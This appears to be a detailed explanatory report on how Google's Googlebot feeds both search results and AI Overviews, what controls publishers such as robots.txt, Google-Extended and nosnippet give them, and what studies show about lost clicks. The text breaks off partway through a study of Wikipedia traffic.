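# Google's use of its search crawler for AI, and how publishers are resisting it

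## The exchange of crawling for visitors, and why it is in dispute

Googlebot is the program Google uses to collect web pages for its search engine. Since May 2024, Google has also used those pages to generate AI answers, which appear directly in Google Search with links to some of the pages behind them. Publishers (here, anyone who makes content available on the web, from a news group to a single blogger) had for decades let Googlebot copy their pages because Google sent them readers. Many now complain that the AI answers keep those readers on Google. Until 2026, a publisher could stay out of the answers only by leaving Google Search or giving up the extract of text under its link. That year, the UK competition authority and the infrastructure company Cloudflare pressed Google for a better option, and Google introduced a setting that lets a site keep its pages out of the AI answers.

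### Crawlers, the index and robots.txt

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Googlebot, Google's crawler, finds new addresses through links on pages it already knows, lists that sites supply, and submissions through Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners. The addresses go into a queue. According to PPC Land, a trade news site on digital marketing, Googlebot may return to the front page of a busy news site every few minutes but wait a month before revisiting a page that never changes.

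After Googlebot fetches a page, Google carries out two more steps, which it calls indexing and serving. To index the page, Google's systems analyse its text, images and video, judge what it is relevant to, and store the result in a very large database, the index. To serve results, they match a reader's query against the index and display what fits. A search therefore uses Google's stored record of the web rather than the live web, so Google has little to show from a page that Googlebot has never fetched. Google takes no payment for crawling, indexing or ranking, so its exchange with the sites it lists has been in kind.

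A site tells crawlers what they may fetch in a text file named robots.txt. The Dutch engineer Martijn Koster proposed the convention in 1994, before Google existed, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, made it a formal one only in 2022. Two lines are enough to keep Googlebot away from part of a site:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /recipes/
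```

The first line names the crawler, and the second names the part of the site it should not visit. The file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. AI companies are expected to follow robots.txt, according to The Information, but are not legally required to. To enforce its instructions, a publisher has to block the crawler at its own server or hire a company such as Cloudflare to do so.

The file has another limit, which causes much of the present dispute. Koster's convention covers fetching pages but has no way to express what a company may do with them afterwards. Gary Illyes of Google said in a video in October 2026 that robots.txt covers crawling, not the use of content, as Southern reported in *Google's Illyes* (2026). Companies still use the file to address the use of content because it is the one place every crawler already looks. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI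 and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that, about a week after Southern's report, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to honour a new robots.txt entry that names no crawler and only states a preference about AI training.

### What publishers got in return

The exchange of crawling for visitors is an informal arrangement, and people describe its terms differently. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* describes it as a nearly 30-year-old bargain in which a site lets a search engine crawl it, the search engine sends visitors, and the site turns those visitors into a business through advertisements, subscriptions or simply an audience. Cloudflare explains elsewhere that sites funded by advertising admitted search crawlers for decades because their income depends on how many times people view their pages, and the crawlers raised that number.

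McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, instead describe a "social contract" in which a search engine may use a site's content freely if it gives credit by linking to the source. This amounted to the same thing as exchanging crawling for visitors when a search result was little more than a link. An AI answer that cites a page also gives a form of credit, but if the reader never follows the link, the publisher receives no visitor and no income. McKay and Spina regard the links in AI answers as an optional extra to the main text.

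NDTV's *Google Is Turning The Internet Into Its Own Prison*, an opinion piece, cites a 2004 interview in which Google co-founder Larry Page said the company wanted to get people out of Google and to the right place as fast as it could. Google maintains that it still does this. In *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, two of its vice-presidents, Stein and Zaidi (2025), say that Search and other Google products send billions of clicks to the web each day. Publishers cannot tell from that figure whether the traffic is growing or shrinking, or who receives it.

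### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google's AI answers come mainly in two forms. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary results for some queries. AI Mode is a separate, conversational search page where users can ask Google's Gemini model a question and follow-ups. According to Briefly's *Does Google want to kill the web?*, Google began rolling out AI Overviews in May 2024 and introduced AI Mode in May 2025.

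AI Overviews and AI Mode may both use what Google calls "query fan-out", in which the system turns one question into several related searches and builds its answer from the results. Google's *AI features and your website* describes AI Overviews as a way to get the gist of a complicated topic and a starting point for exploring links, and AI Mode as suited to questions that would previously have taken several searches. Google also says there that people who see AI Overviews visit a greater diversity of websites, but even if that is true, a given publisher may still lose visits.

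Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reports that by 3 June 2026, AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly active users and AI Mode had over one billion. Because an AI Overview appears whether or not the reader wanted one, the first figure measures the feature's reach better than it measures how many people would choose it. Reach is what matters to a publisher deciding whether to stay out of AI answers.

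### Three uses of one page

Suppose a food blogger publishes a recipe for red lentil soup on a page with a photograph and advertisements. Googlebot fetches the page. Google can then use the copy in three different ways, and most of the confusion in this dispute comes from failing to distinguish them.

When someone searches for "red lentil soup", Google can list a recipe blog's page with its title, a line or two of text and a link. The extract doesn't give the quantities or the method, so a reader who wants them clicks the link. The blog gains a visit and earns a little money from advertisements. This is the old exchange, and it works because the search result is of limited use without the page.

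Google can ground an AI answer in a web page, which means giving the model retrieved pages when someone asks a question so that its answer draws on them. Suppose someone asks how long red lentils need and whether to soak them first. Google's system finds a blogger's recipe in its index, along with some others, and passes their text to the model, which writes that the lentils need about twenty minutes and no soaking, perhaps with a link to the blog. The reader may click, but already has the answer. If the blogger corrects the cooking time, later answers can change once Googlebot has fetched the new version. If the blogger withdraws the page from this use, Google can stop drawing on it within days.

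Google can also train a model on the page. Training means using pages to set or adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces, and it includes later fine-tuning. The soup recipe is then one of an immense number of texts, and training on it is finished before a user asks for a recipe. Afterwards the model can write a recipe for lentil soup without looking anything up, so there may be no source to link to. Deleting the page doesn't change a model that Google has already trained, and refusing training protects a publisher only against future models.

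Google's help page *Search generative AI control* lists a different control for each use. A "noindex" instruction in a page's code removes the page from Google Search completely. The new Search Console setting keeps a site out of AI answers but leaves it in the ordinary results. To refuse training, a publisher names Google-Extended in robots.txt. Google-Extended is a label that Google's systems check after Googlebot crawls the site, not a separate crawler. It also covers grounding in some products outside Search, including the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, Google's service for companies that build on its models, according to PPC Land. So the food blogger who added Google-Extended to robots.txt in 2024 had refused training but could still find the recipe summarised in an AI Overview.

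Other companies classify these uses differently. Cloudflare (2026) divides automated visitors into Search, Agent and Training, and defines Search as crawling that indexes content to answer questions about it later, in return for visits or other fair compensation. Both the list of links and the AI answer fit that definition, so a publisher that "allows search" in Cloudflare's sense has not made clear whether it allows grounding.

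Publishers treat AI training and search differently when they can. Rijo reported in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026) that about 17% of the sites on Cloudflare's network block AI training, while under 1% block search. Very few want to disappear from search results, and Cloudflare argues that publishers therefore cannot risk blocking Googlebot and have had to accept whatever else Google does with the pages it fetches for Search.

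### The parties, and one columnist's case

Publishers are one party to the dispute, and small ones are the most vulnerable. Nicolas Bouliane, who runs the independent site All About Berlin, wrote in the summer of 2026 that at the current pace it would not survive into 2027, a forecast The Ringer (2026) links to dwindling traffic from Google. Google, which runs the search engine, the crawler and the AI answers, disputes that websites in general are losing much traffic. Its head of Search, Liz Reid, calls overall traffic to websites "relatively stable". Cloudflare protects and speeds up websites, handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, and sells its customers tools to admit or block crawlers. In June 2026 the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI search, as Reuters reported in *Google must let UK publishers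 opt out of AI search under new rules* (2026). When the CMA first consulted on such rules, Google replied in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it had offered controls for years, and that the subject was complex because changes could affect how people find information and how sites get found.

Parmy Olson made the case against Google in a Bloomberg opinion column, *Google's AI Is Killing the Web. Now The Web Is Fighting Back* (2026), which the Indian news site ThePrint republished on 11 August. She argues that Google broke the old bargain of crawling in return for visitors by using its search infrastructure to strengthen its AI products. Because sites cannot turn Googlebot away, she writes, it reaches 3.2 times as much of the web as OpenAI's crawler and 4.8 times as much as Microsoft's, an advantage no rival can copy. The figures come from Matthew Prince, chief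 executive of Cloudflare, which has a commercial interest in the dispute. Olson expects people to have less reason to produce original information if machines read and rewrite the web without sending visitors back. She adds that Google considered an opt-out in 2024 and decided against it, as internal slides from a US antitrust case show.

Olson asks for crawler separation, in which Google would use one crawler for search and another, identifiable crawler for AI. Under an opt-out setting, Googlebot still collects the page, and the publisher has to trust Google not to use it where the publisher has opted out. With two crawlers, the publisher could block the AI crawler itself. Olson prefers this to a blanket ban on collecting data for AI training, and to a vague demand that AI companies pay. Google has shown no sign of separating its crawlers. The *Changelog* for its crawling documentation,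 which runs to 24 November 2026, lists no separate crawler for AI answers.

Olson's column is strongest on trust and weaker on detail. She writes that bundling makes it hard to block AI training without losing search traffic, but Google says publishers have been able to do this through Google-Extended since 2023. Publishers lacked a clean way to refuse grounding in Search. She also attributes more than 57% of web traffic to AI agents, but *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* reports that Cloudflare's figure covers requests from automated systems of every kind. Neither slip undermines her proposal, but the first affects what a second crawler would need to do, because a crawler for training alone would leave AI Overviews unchanged.

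### Timeline, May 2024 to December 2026

- **May 2024:** Google begins to roll out AI Overviews.
- **May 2025:** Google introduces AI Mode.
- **24 September 2025:** Cloudflare (2025) announces its Content Signals Policy, with which sites can state separate wishes about search, AI input and AI training.
- **March 2026:** Google confirms to the CMA that it is developing opt-out controls.
- **3 June 2026:** The CMA imposes its order, the Publisher Conduct Requirement, and Google starts to test the Search Console setting with some UK sites.
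- **1 July 2026:** Cloudflare announces rules under which, from 15 September, a site that blocks training would also block Googlebot, as Search Engine Journal explained.
- **21 August 2026:** Cloudflare revises the plan so that cooperating crawlers keep their access for search, according to PPC Land.
- **31 August 2026:** Google opens the Search Console setting to all websites worldwide, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) confirmed.
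- **15 September 2026:** Cloudflare presents a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft in *Have it both ways* (2026), and sites can refuse training without blocking Googlebot.
- **30 October 2026:** Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pledge to honour a shared no-training signal, drafted by an engineer at Anthropic; Microsoft sets the first start date, 1 February 2027.
- **3 December 2026:** The main obligations of the UK order fall due, with page-level controls on grounding to follow on 3 March 2027.

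## How one crawler supplies both search results and AI answers

When Googlebot fetches the food blogger's page on red lentil soup, the blogger cannot tell from the visit what Google will do with the copy. Google decides that later, inside its own systems, and a web server can only accept or refuse the visit. Most of the problems with the controls publishers had before June 2026 stem from this limitation.

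### From Googlebot's request to a ranked link

Google first checks the site's robots.txt. It generally keeps a copy of that file for up to 24 hours, according to Rijo's *Explaining Google-Extended* (2026), so a change may not take effect for a day.

If the file permits the visit, one of Google's machines requests the page. The request includes a user-agent header, a short text that names the visiting program. Anyone can write "Googlebot" there, so Google gives site owners two other details to check, the internet address the request came from and the host name assigned to that address.

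A server's first reply rarely contains the whole page, because images, scripts and other files arrive separately. Google therefore renders the page, loading everything much as a reader's browser would. Google says the median mobile page is 2.3 megabytes, up from 816 kilobytes in earlier years, and has more than 60 files to load. It also says it may have to crawl a page several times to get a representative picture. Google usually renders a page before indexing it but does not guarantee to, according to its *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications*.

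At this point Google also reads any instructions in the page's code. The most common is the robots meta tag, which tells search engines whether they may list the page and how much of it they may show. If robots.txt keeps Googlebot away from the recipe page, a tag there has no effect because Google never reads it.

Google then adds the page to its index. Its ranking systems later draw on the index to produce search results, each with a title, a link and an extract of text (which Google calls a "snippet").

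### From the same index to an AI answer

Google's AI answers draw on the same stored copies of web pages as its search results. When someone asks a question, the model may first generate several related searches, a technique called query fan-out. In Google's example, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Google's ordinary ranking systems run these searches against the ordinary index, and the model writes its response from the pages they retrieve.

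A page can appear in an AI answer only if it is in the index and Google is allowed to show it with a snippet. Since 2026, the site must also not have opted out through the Search Console setting. Eligible pages aren't always included. Google says AI Overviews and AI Mode may use different models and techniques, so they can draw on different pages for the same question. Often, no AI Overview appears at all.

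In *Google's AI advantage*, Maria Palmieri and Sebastian Hufnagel of Cloudflare write that AI Overviews and AI Mode rely on fetching live information from the internet in response to users' queries, whereas Google says the model works from pages retrieved from its index. The difference matters to publishers because a live fetch would appear in their server logs when the user asks the question, and they could refuse it. Retrieval from the index leaves no trace on the publisher's side.

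Google can also use the copy for training. It says it may use crawled data more than once to spare sites repeat requests. This reduces the load on the blogger's server, but it also means the blogger can't work out how many times Google uses the recipe by counting Googlebot's visits.

### Names in a request and names only in robots.txt

Most crawlers send requests under the same name that publishers use for them in robots.txt. Googlebot does this, as does GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI introduced in August 2023. A publisher who wants to keep GPTBot out can disallow it in robots.txt, check the server's log to see whether it complies, and block it at the server if it doesn't.

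Google-Extended is what Google calls a "product token", a name used only in robots.txt. No program requests pages under that name, so publishers can't find it in their server logs or block it with a firewall.

Some press reports have wrongly described Google-Extended as a separate crawler. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Is The New Google Crawler To Block Bard Or Google AI* makes the mistake in its headline, although it quotes Google's statement that Google-Extended has no user-agent string of its own. Bloomberg wrote that Google uses "a separate crawler" for some AI products such as Gemini, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Website Owners Have Decreasing Control Over Their Presentation in Google's Results*. The confusion is understandable because Google does run a crawler with a similar purpose. Google-CloudVertexBot, which Google lists beside Google-Extended, fetches pages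 at a site owner's request for building an AI agent on Vertex AI.

When a publisher disallows Google-Extended in robots.txt, Google still has the publisher's text and only promises not to use it in certain ways. A publisher who mistakes Google-Extended for a crawler will think the rule keeps Google from getting the text.

Google has expanded what it promises publishers through Google-Extended. When it launched the control on 28 September 2023, it said publishers could use it to choose whether their sites "help improve" Bard (now Gemini) and Vertex AI. On 25 April 2025, after complaints that this was unclear, Google rewrote the description to name training and grounding separately. Neither version covered AI answers in Search. In 2026 Google extended the promise to training the models that generate those answers, and its help page for the Search Console setting now directs publishers to Google-Extended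 to control that training. Google says it gave Google-Extended its own documentation page on 24 November 2026 to explain better what it covers.

Fewer publishers have used Google-Extended than have blocked OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, according to counts collected by Rijo. The Reuters Institute found that by the end of 2023, 24% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries had refused to let Google use their content for AI, and 48% had refused OpenAI. In December 2025, the software vendor BuzzStream found that 46% of 100 leading British and American news sites used Google-Extended and 62% blocked GPTBot. Among the American sites, 58% used Google-Extended, compared with 29% of the British ones.

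The gap is a little odd if, as Google says, Google-Extended neither affects a site's inclusion in Search nor serves as a ranking signal. Perhaps publishers don't believe Google, or don't want to take the chance. There is little evidence either way. Rijo cites a study by Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of weekly visits within six weeks, but the study counted Google-Extended together with other companies' crawlers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of blocking Google-Extended.

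### The controls available before June 2026

A publisher who wanted to limit Google's use of a page had the following means.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves in place | Cost to the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowing Googlebot in robots.txt | New fetching for Search, and with it fresh text for results and AI answers | Possibly a bare listing, because robots.txt governs crawling and not removal from Search | Most or all visits from Google Search |
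| `noindex` tag | Any appearance in Search, including in AI answers | Fetching by Googlebot | All visits from Google Search |
| `nosnippet` tag | The extract under the link, and use of the page as a direct input to AI Overviews and AI Mode | The link, and the page's place in the index | Fewer clicks on a link with no description |
| `max-snippet` tag | Extracts and AI input beyond a set number of characters | Anything within the limit | A shorter extract |
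| `data-nosnippet` attribute | Display of marked passages | The rest of the page | The labour of marking passages |
| Google-Extended in robots.txt | Training of future Gemini models; grounding in the Gemini apps and on Vertex AI | Links and AI answers in Search; until 2026, training for Search's own AI | None in ranking, according to Google |

Only the tags in the middle of the table let a publisher stay in search results and out of AI answers, but they also remove or shorten the extract shown in those results. Google developed these tags to control previews. A site owner could not show searchers a page's description while withholding its text from the model.

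The traffic a publisher loses when its search results have no description is hard to estimate exactly. The best-known figure comes from an experiment with reduced news previews that Google reported in 2019. Tobitt (2025), in *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping*, quotes Google's finding that even a moderate version, which still showed the title, address and video thumbnail, cut traffic to news publishers by 45%. Google published this while arguing against legislation on news previews, so it had a reason to stress the loss. The test also seems to have reduced previews for news publishers generally, and many readers went to social media and other kinds of site instead. A single publisher using nosnippet would compete with rivals that kept their descriptions, which might be worse. Still, having published this figure, Google can hardly argue that publishers lose little by giving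 up the description.

Google told the technology site Engadget that when a publisher blocks an entire article from AI Overviews, its search systems still use the full text for ranking and can still list the page, according to The Decoder's *Google uses its search dominance to push publishers into AI overviews*. The blogger's recipe might therefore stay in third place but attract fewer readers there.

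The tags also have technical limits. They mostly don't apply to structured data, such as the labelled ingredients and cooking times that many recipe sites supply, so a recipe with nosnippet can still appear in Google's row of recipe cards. Max-snippet does not override a licence agreement between a publisher and Google. A change to a tag takes effect only after Googlebot revisits the page, which Google estimates takes several days to several months.

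### A sample robots.txt file

Suppose the food blogger wants to stay in Google Search, refuse AI training where possible, and let Gemini use a few free recipes as a sample. The file might read:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: Google-Extended
Allow: /free-recipes/
Disallow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /login/
```

The first two lines form a group for Googlebot. They keep it out of the drafts folder but let it fetch the rest of the site, because they contain no other rules.

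In the second group, "User-agent: Google-Extended" looks like the line for Googlebot, but Google applies the rules to pages that Googlebot has already fetched. "Disallow: /" withholds the whole site from the uses Google-Extended covers, and "Allow: /free-recipes/" makes an exception because the longer, more specific path takes precedence. Google's own example similarly allows one archived page and disallows the rest of its directory.

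The third group tells GPTBot to stay off the site altogether.

The asterisk in the last group stands for every crawler not named elsewhere in the file, and the group keeps those crawlers out of the login pages. It doesn't apply to Googlebot, because Google follows only the most specific group that matches a crawler. To keep Googlebot out of the login pages too, the blogger has to repeat the line in the first group.

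None of this keeps the lentil soup out of AI Overviews. For that, before June 2026, the blogger would have had to leave the recipe open to Googlebot and put a tag in the page itself:

```
<meta name="robots" content="nosnippet">
```

If a blogger had also blocked Googlebot from crawling the recipe folder, the tag would have had no effect, because Google would never have read it.

### The April 2024 slides

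Google had considered offering something better, as the internal slides that Olson mentions show. They come from the US government's antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, in which the judge, Amit Mehta, ruled against the company in August 2024. The set, Google's *Search (incl SGE) Publisher Controls* (2024), was an exhibit at the later hearings on remedies, and Google last updated it on 12 April 2024, a month before AI Overviews began to roll out. SGE, or Search Generative Experience, was the earlier name for AI Overviews. The slides, by the product manager Chetna Bindra, set out six options:

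1. Change nothing. A publisher dissatisfied with the existing limits on display could leave the index.
2. Add no new control, but tell publishers that nosnippet limits grounding as well as display.
3. Let publishers exclude sections of their content from indexing, training and display.
4. Let publishers opt out at the level of display. In one variation they could stay out of features that answer a question directly and keep their ordinary extracts and ranking.
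5. Let publishers keep their content from appearing in SGE, while Google went on using it for training.
6. Let publishers refuse grounding in SGE separately from training.

The slides label the first option "likely unstable" and the sixth a "hard red line", according to Tobitt's report in the trade publication Press Gazette. They recommend the second, at least as a holding position. They advise Google to "silently update" its guidance and not to describe nosnippet as an opt-out from training or grounding. The reason they give for excluding grounding is that it "is evolving into a space for monetization", though a note adds that there might be some flexibility on this after a meeting.

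The remark about money drew the most attention from people who negotiate for publishers. Brooke Hartley Moy, whose company Infactory works with publishers on AI, said in NDTV's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options In AI Search* that publishers had begun to see grounding as something they could sell. If Google uses their content this way without asking, they lose one of their main bargaining chips.

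Google replied that the document was an early list of options and did not reflect feasibility or actual decisions. This is partly fair, because the slides contain a recommendation but no record of anyone approving it. But Google's later actions closely match the second option. AI Overviews launched without a new control, and in November 2024 Google advised publishers who wanted to stay out of them to use nosnippet. Google now states in its documentation that the tag keeps a page from being a direct input to AI answers, so this did eventually become public. The Search Console setting Google introduced two years later resembles the fifth and sixth options combined.

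### The May 2025 testimony

The other disclosure, about training, came on 2 May 2025, when Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, testified at the remedies trial. Diana Aguilar, a Justice Department lawyer, asked whether the search division, once it had the Gemini model, could train it on data that publishers had opted out of training. Collins answered, "Correct - for use in search." He explained that the opt-out applied to DeepMind's work and that other parts of Google could train the models further for their own products, Alba reported for Bloomberg in *Google can train search AI with web content after AI opt-out*.

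Aguilar then produced an internal document from August 2024. It showed that Google had started with 160 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model learns from, and removed 80 billion because publishers had opted out. When the judge asked, Collins confirmed that the opt-outs had removed half the tokens. Companies train large models on trillions of tokens, so the 160 billion were probably only part of Gemini's training data. Still, the removals show that DeepMind was acting on publishers' refusals.

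Collins's answer established what the search division was free to do, but not how much of the withheld text it had used. When Aguilar asked how much additional data the division had, Collins did not know.

Olson's complaint about refusing AI training was therefore partly justified. Google-Extended let publishers refuse training for Gemini outside Search without losing search traffic, but it did not let them do the same for the AI in Search, according to Google's own witness. A publisher who took "AI training" to include AI Overviews would have been misled.

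Google's stated policy has changed since the testimony. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) reports that Google told the UK inquiry it could exclude content withheld through Google-Extended when fine-tuning models used only to write AI answers. Google also said it could not feasibly remove content those models had already been trained on. The models behind AI Overviews may therefore still contain older articles from a publisher that added Google-Extended in 2023.

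### Google's reason for the design

Google says it ties AI answers to Googlebot because AI and search are technically entwined, which is how a spokesperson described them to Bloomberg. Its guidance for site owners has called AI "integral to how Search functions" and given this as the reason that rules for Googlebot are the way to control crawling for Search.

Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, gave the company's fullest argument against letting publishers opt out of individual AI features in court on 6 May 2025. The Justice Department had proposed letting publishers refuse training for each model and product separately. Reid objected that a results page may contain several AI features and that Google doesn't build a separate model for each. If a publisher could be in one feature and out of another, she said, every feature would need its own model, which would require many more chips and slow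 down responses.

This argument is reasonable as far as training is concerned. When two features run on the same model, it is hard to remove a recipe from the model for one feature and keep it for the other. Google similarly told the CMA that models that help write AI answers also help judge relevance, so withholding a publisher's text from fine-tuning might make Google worse at ranking that publisher. Some publishers replied that the generating and ranking systems were already separate.

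The argument that search and AI are too entwined to separate is much weaker for grounding, where Google passes a page's text to the model to answer a question. Google can leave a page out of an answer by checking a marker before it passes the text on, without retraining anything. Nosnippet already worked this way for individual pages. A common index and common ranking systems therefore explain why Google has one crawler and one store of pages, but not why a publisher had to give up its search extract to keep its text out of an AI answer. Google's warning in January 2026 that new controls must avoid "breaking Search" was about a fragmented or confusing experience for users, which is a product concern rather than a technical one. Google began testing a control less than five months later.

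### Why few sites block Googlebot

Publishers that dislike these terms can block Googlebot, but hardly any do, mainly because Google has about 90% of the search market in the UK and, according to Bloomberg, more than 90% overall. Tobitt reports that Matt Rogerson of the Financial Times called this an "unenviable choice" between becoming invisible to nearly everyone who searches and letting Google take the content without paying for it.

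Cloudflare has tried to measure websites' reluctance to block Googlebot. Palmieri and Hufnagel looked at customers using AI Crawl Control, Cloudflare's tool for blocking AI crawlers, between July 2025 and January 2026. Nearly seven times as many websites blocked other popular AI crawlers, such as GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot, Microsoft's search crawler. These sites blocked crawlers at the network level, which is stronger evidence than a line in robots.txt. But the sample consists of sites already interested in controlling AI crawlers, so the ratio may not hold for the whole web. Cloudflare also checked robots.txt files and found that almost no site disallowed Googlebot entirely. Sites that exclude it from some pages often do so for pages with no value in search, such as login pages.

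Palmieri and Hufnagel also sampled unique web addresses on Cloudflare's network over two months and counted how many each crawler had successfully fetched. Googlebot had fetched roughly 8%. That was 1.76 times as many addresses as GPTBot, 1.70 times as many as ClaudeBot, 3.26 times as many as Bingbot and 167 times as many as the crawler of the AI search company Perplexity.

The figure for OpenAI, 1.76, is still a considerable lead, but it is well below the 3.2 that Olson quotes from Matthew Prince. Prince may have been using a different period or counting method. The 1.76 figure is safer to use because it comes from a published measurement with a stated method, which the 3.2 lacks.

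It is less certain whether Googlebot's lead comes from publishers' fear of blocking it. A crawler may reach fewer pages because sites block it or because its owner chooses to fetch fewer. Cloudflare counts Bingbot with Googlebot among the crawlers that few sites block, yet Bingbot reached less of the sample than GPTBot, which many sites do block. Access alone evidently doesn't produce coverage, and some of Googlebot's lead must come from the scale at which Google crawls.

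Cloudflare has a stake in how people read these numbers. Palmieri and Hufnagel published them in the week the CMA opened its consultation, to argue that the regulator should make Google split Googlebot into separate crawlers by purpose. Cloudflare's blocking tool is of little use against Googlebot because its customers are afraid to block that crawler, but they could use the tool on a separate Google crawler for AI.

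## Whether AI answers reduce visits to publishers' sites

Google and many publishers disagree about whether AI answers reduce visits to websites. Google has the complete record of clicks from its results pages but has published very little of it, so researchers have had to track samples of people as they search or infer the effect from websites' traffic. Most researchers have found a drop in visits, and the one large experiment found a big drop, but the size depends on the kind of search and site.

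### Clicks with and without a summary

The best-known figures come from the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation that first published them in July 2025. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed browsing in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had installed tracking software. The participants made 68,879 distinct Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the AI Overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

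This gap doesn't prove that summaries stop people from clicking, because Google chooses which searches get one. It shows summaries more often for long queries, questions, and queries containing both a noun and a verb. Someone who types "how long do red lentils take to cook" wants one fact, and might have found it without clicking, in the extract under a link, even before AI Overviews existed. Someone who types the name of a recipe blog wants to visit it. If Google shows a summary for the first search but not the second, results pages with summaries will get fewer clicks even if nobody reads the summaries.

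Chapekis and colleagues tried to allow for this with a statistical model that accounts for a query's length and form, and for some people clicking more than others, but the gap remained. The model's estimates imply that the odds of a click were about 47% lower when a summary appeared for a plain two-word search, and about 39% lower for a ten-word search. The model can't adjust for what a person wanted, and Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim. They collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost a summary in between.

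Companies that sell search-marketing tools and services have reported larger falls. Ahrefs' *New Research* puts the loss in click rate at 58% for top-ranking pages, which have the most clicks to lose. Ahrefs compared how click rates changed between December 2023, before AI Overviews launched, and December 2025 for 150,000 search terms that show AI Overviews and 150,000 informational terms that don't. This is better than a single snapshot because terms that never attracted many clicks don't count as losses.

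The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that the click rate on queries with AI Overviews fell from 1.76% to 0.61% between 2024 and 2025, as Search Engine Journal reported. In an update, Seer Interactive (2026) reported that click rates were starting to level out in January and February 2026. The agency had expanded its data to 5.47 million queries of more varied types, so the new sample may account for some of the improvement.

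A broader measure is the share of searches that end without any click. SparkToro's *In 2026, Less than One Third of Google Searches* (2026) puts it at 68% in the US for January to April 2026, up from about 60% in 2024. The US market-research company attributes most of the rise to AI Overviews. But the share was already growing long before Google introduced them, from about 45% in 2016.

SparkToro also used different companies' panels of web users for 2024 (Datos) and 2026 (Similarweb), and the choice of panel greatly affects the results. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows* gives 232 clicks to outside websites per 1,000 searches on Similarweb's panel. Search Engine Journal reported elsewhere that 40% of US searches on the Datos panel sent a click to an outside website, a record low for that series. Both panels suggest a decline, but comparing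 them can't show how steep it was.

### An experiment that hid the summaries

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) removed AI Overviews for randomly chosen users, so that their comparison didn't depend on which searches Google chose to show them for. They recruited 1,065 people in the US through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension that recorded their searches for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, the extension also deleted every AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure if they had.

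Google showed a summary, or would have shown one, on 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who had it hidden. The summary therefore reduced outside clicks by about 38% and raised the share of searches without any from 54% to 72%. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate, 0.63 and 0.66 per search, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. A revised version of the paper from June 2026 puts the reduction at 39.8%, according to PPC Land.

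With the summaries hidden, searches that would have triggered one drew 0.61 clicks, close to the 0.66 for other searches. When summaries were shown, then, they caused most of the gap in clicks between the two kinds of search in this sample. The Pew study's raw comparison may therefore be closer to the true effect than one would expect from its design.

The loss came almost entirely from summaries at the very top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. There, people made 0.32 clicks per search with the summary and 0.60 without it. Summaries further down made no measurable difference. This fits with people reading the first thing they see, but it doesn't prove that moving a summary down would bring the clicks back, because Google decides the position. PPC Land reports a clear effect for informational searches, which made up 71% of the sample, but none distinguishable from zero when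 people wanted a particular site or something to buy.

The estimate is imprecise. Over two weeks, people with hidden summaries made an average of 7.6 more clicks on the affected searches, with a standard error of 2.0 and a 95% range of roughly 3.6 to 11.5. All the participants used Chrome on a computer, whereas SparkToro assumes that two-thirds of searches take place on phones. The effect could well be larger on phones, where an AI Overview may show no sources until the reader expands it.

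Agarwal and Sen sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode for every search. This group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group across all searches. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed may have liked AI search more than most people do.

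The experiment compares Google search with and without AI Overviews, but no single publisher can remove the summaries from Google. If a food blogger withdraws a lentil recipe from AI answers, Google can still summarise other people's recipes at the top of the page. Agarwal and Sen write that links inside the summaries produced about 8% of all clicks in their data, and they expect a publisher to get little traffic from a page with a summary whether it opts in or out.

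### Wikipedia and Reddit

Two other research teams used Google's rollout of AI Overviews as a natural experiment. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied Wikipedia, which publishes monthly counts of each article's visits from search engines. AI Overviews became standard in the US in May 2024 but didn't reach the European Union until 2025. English Wikipedia gets about 40% of its traffic from the US, and the German and French editions get most of theirs from Europe. So Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared each English article with the German or French article on the same subject, from December 2023 to December 2024.

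Their model has this form:

```
expected visits = exp(article effect + month effect + β × English × after launch)
```

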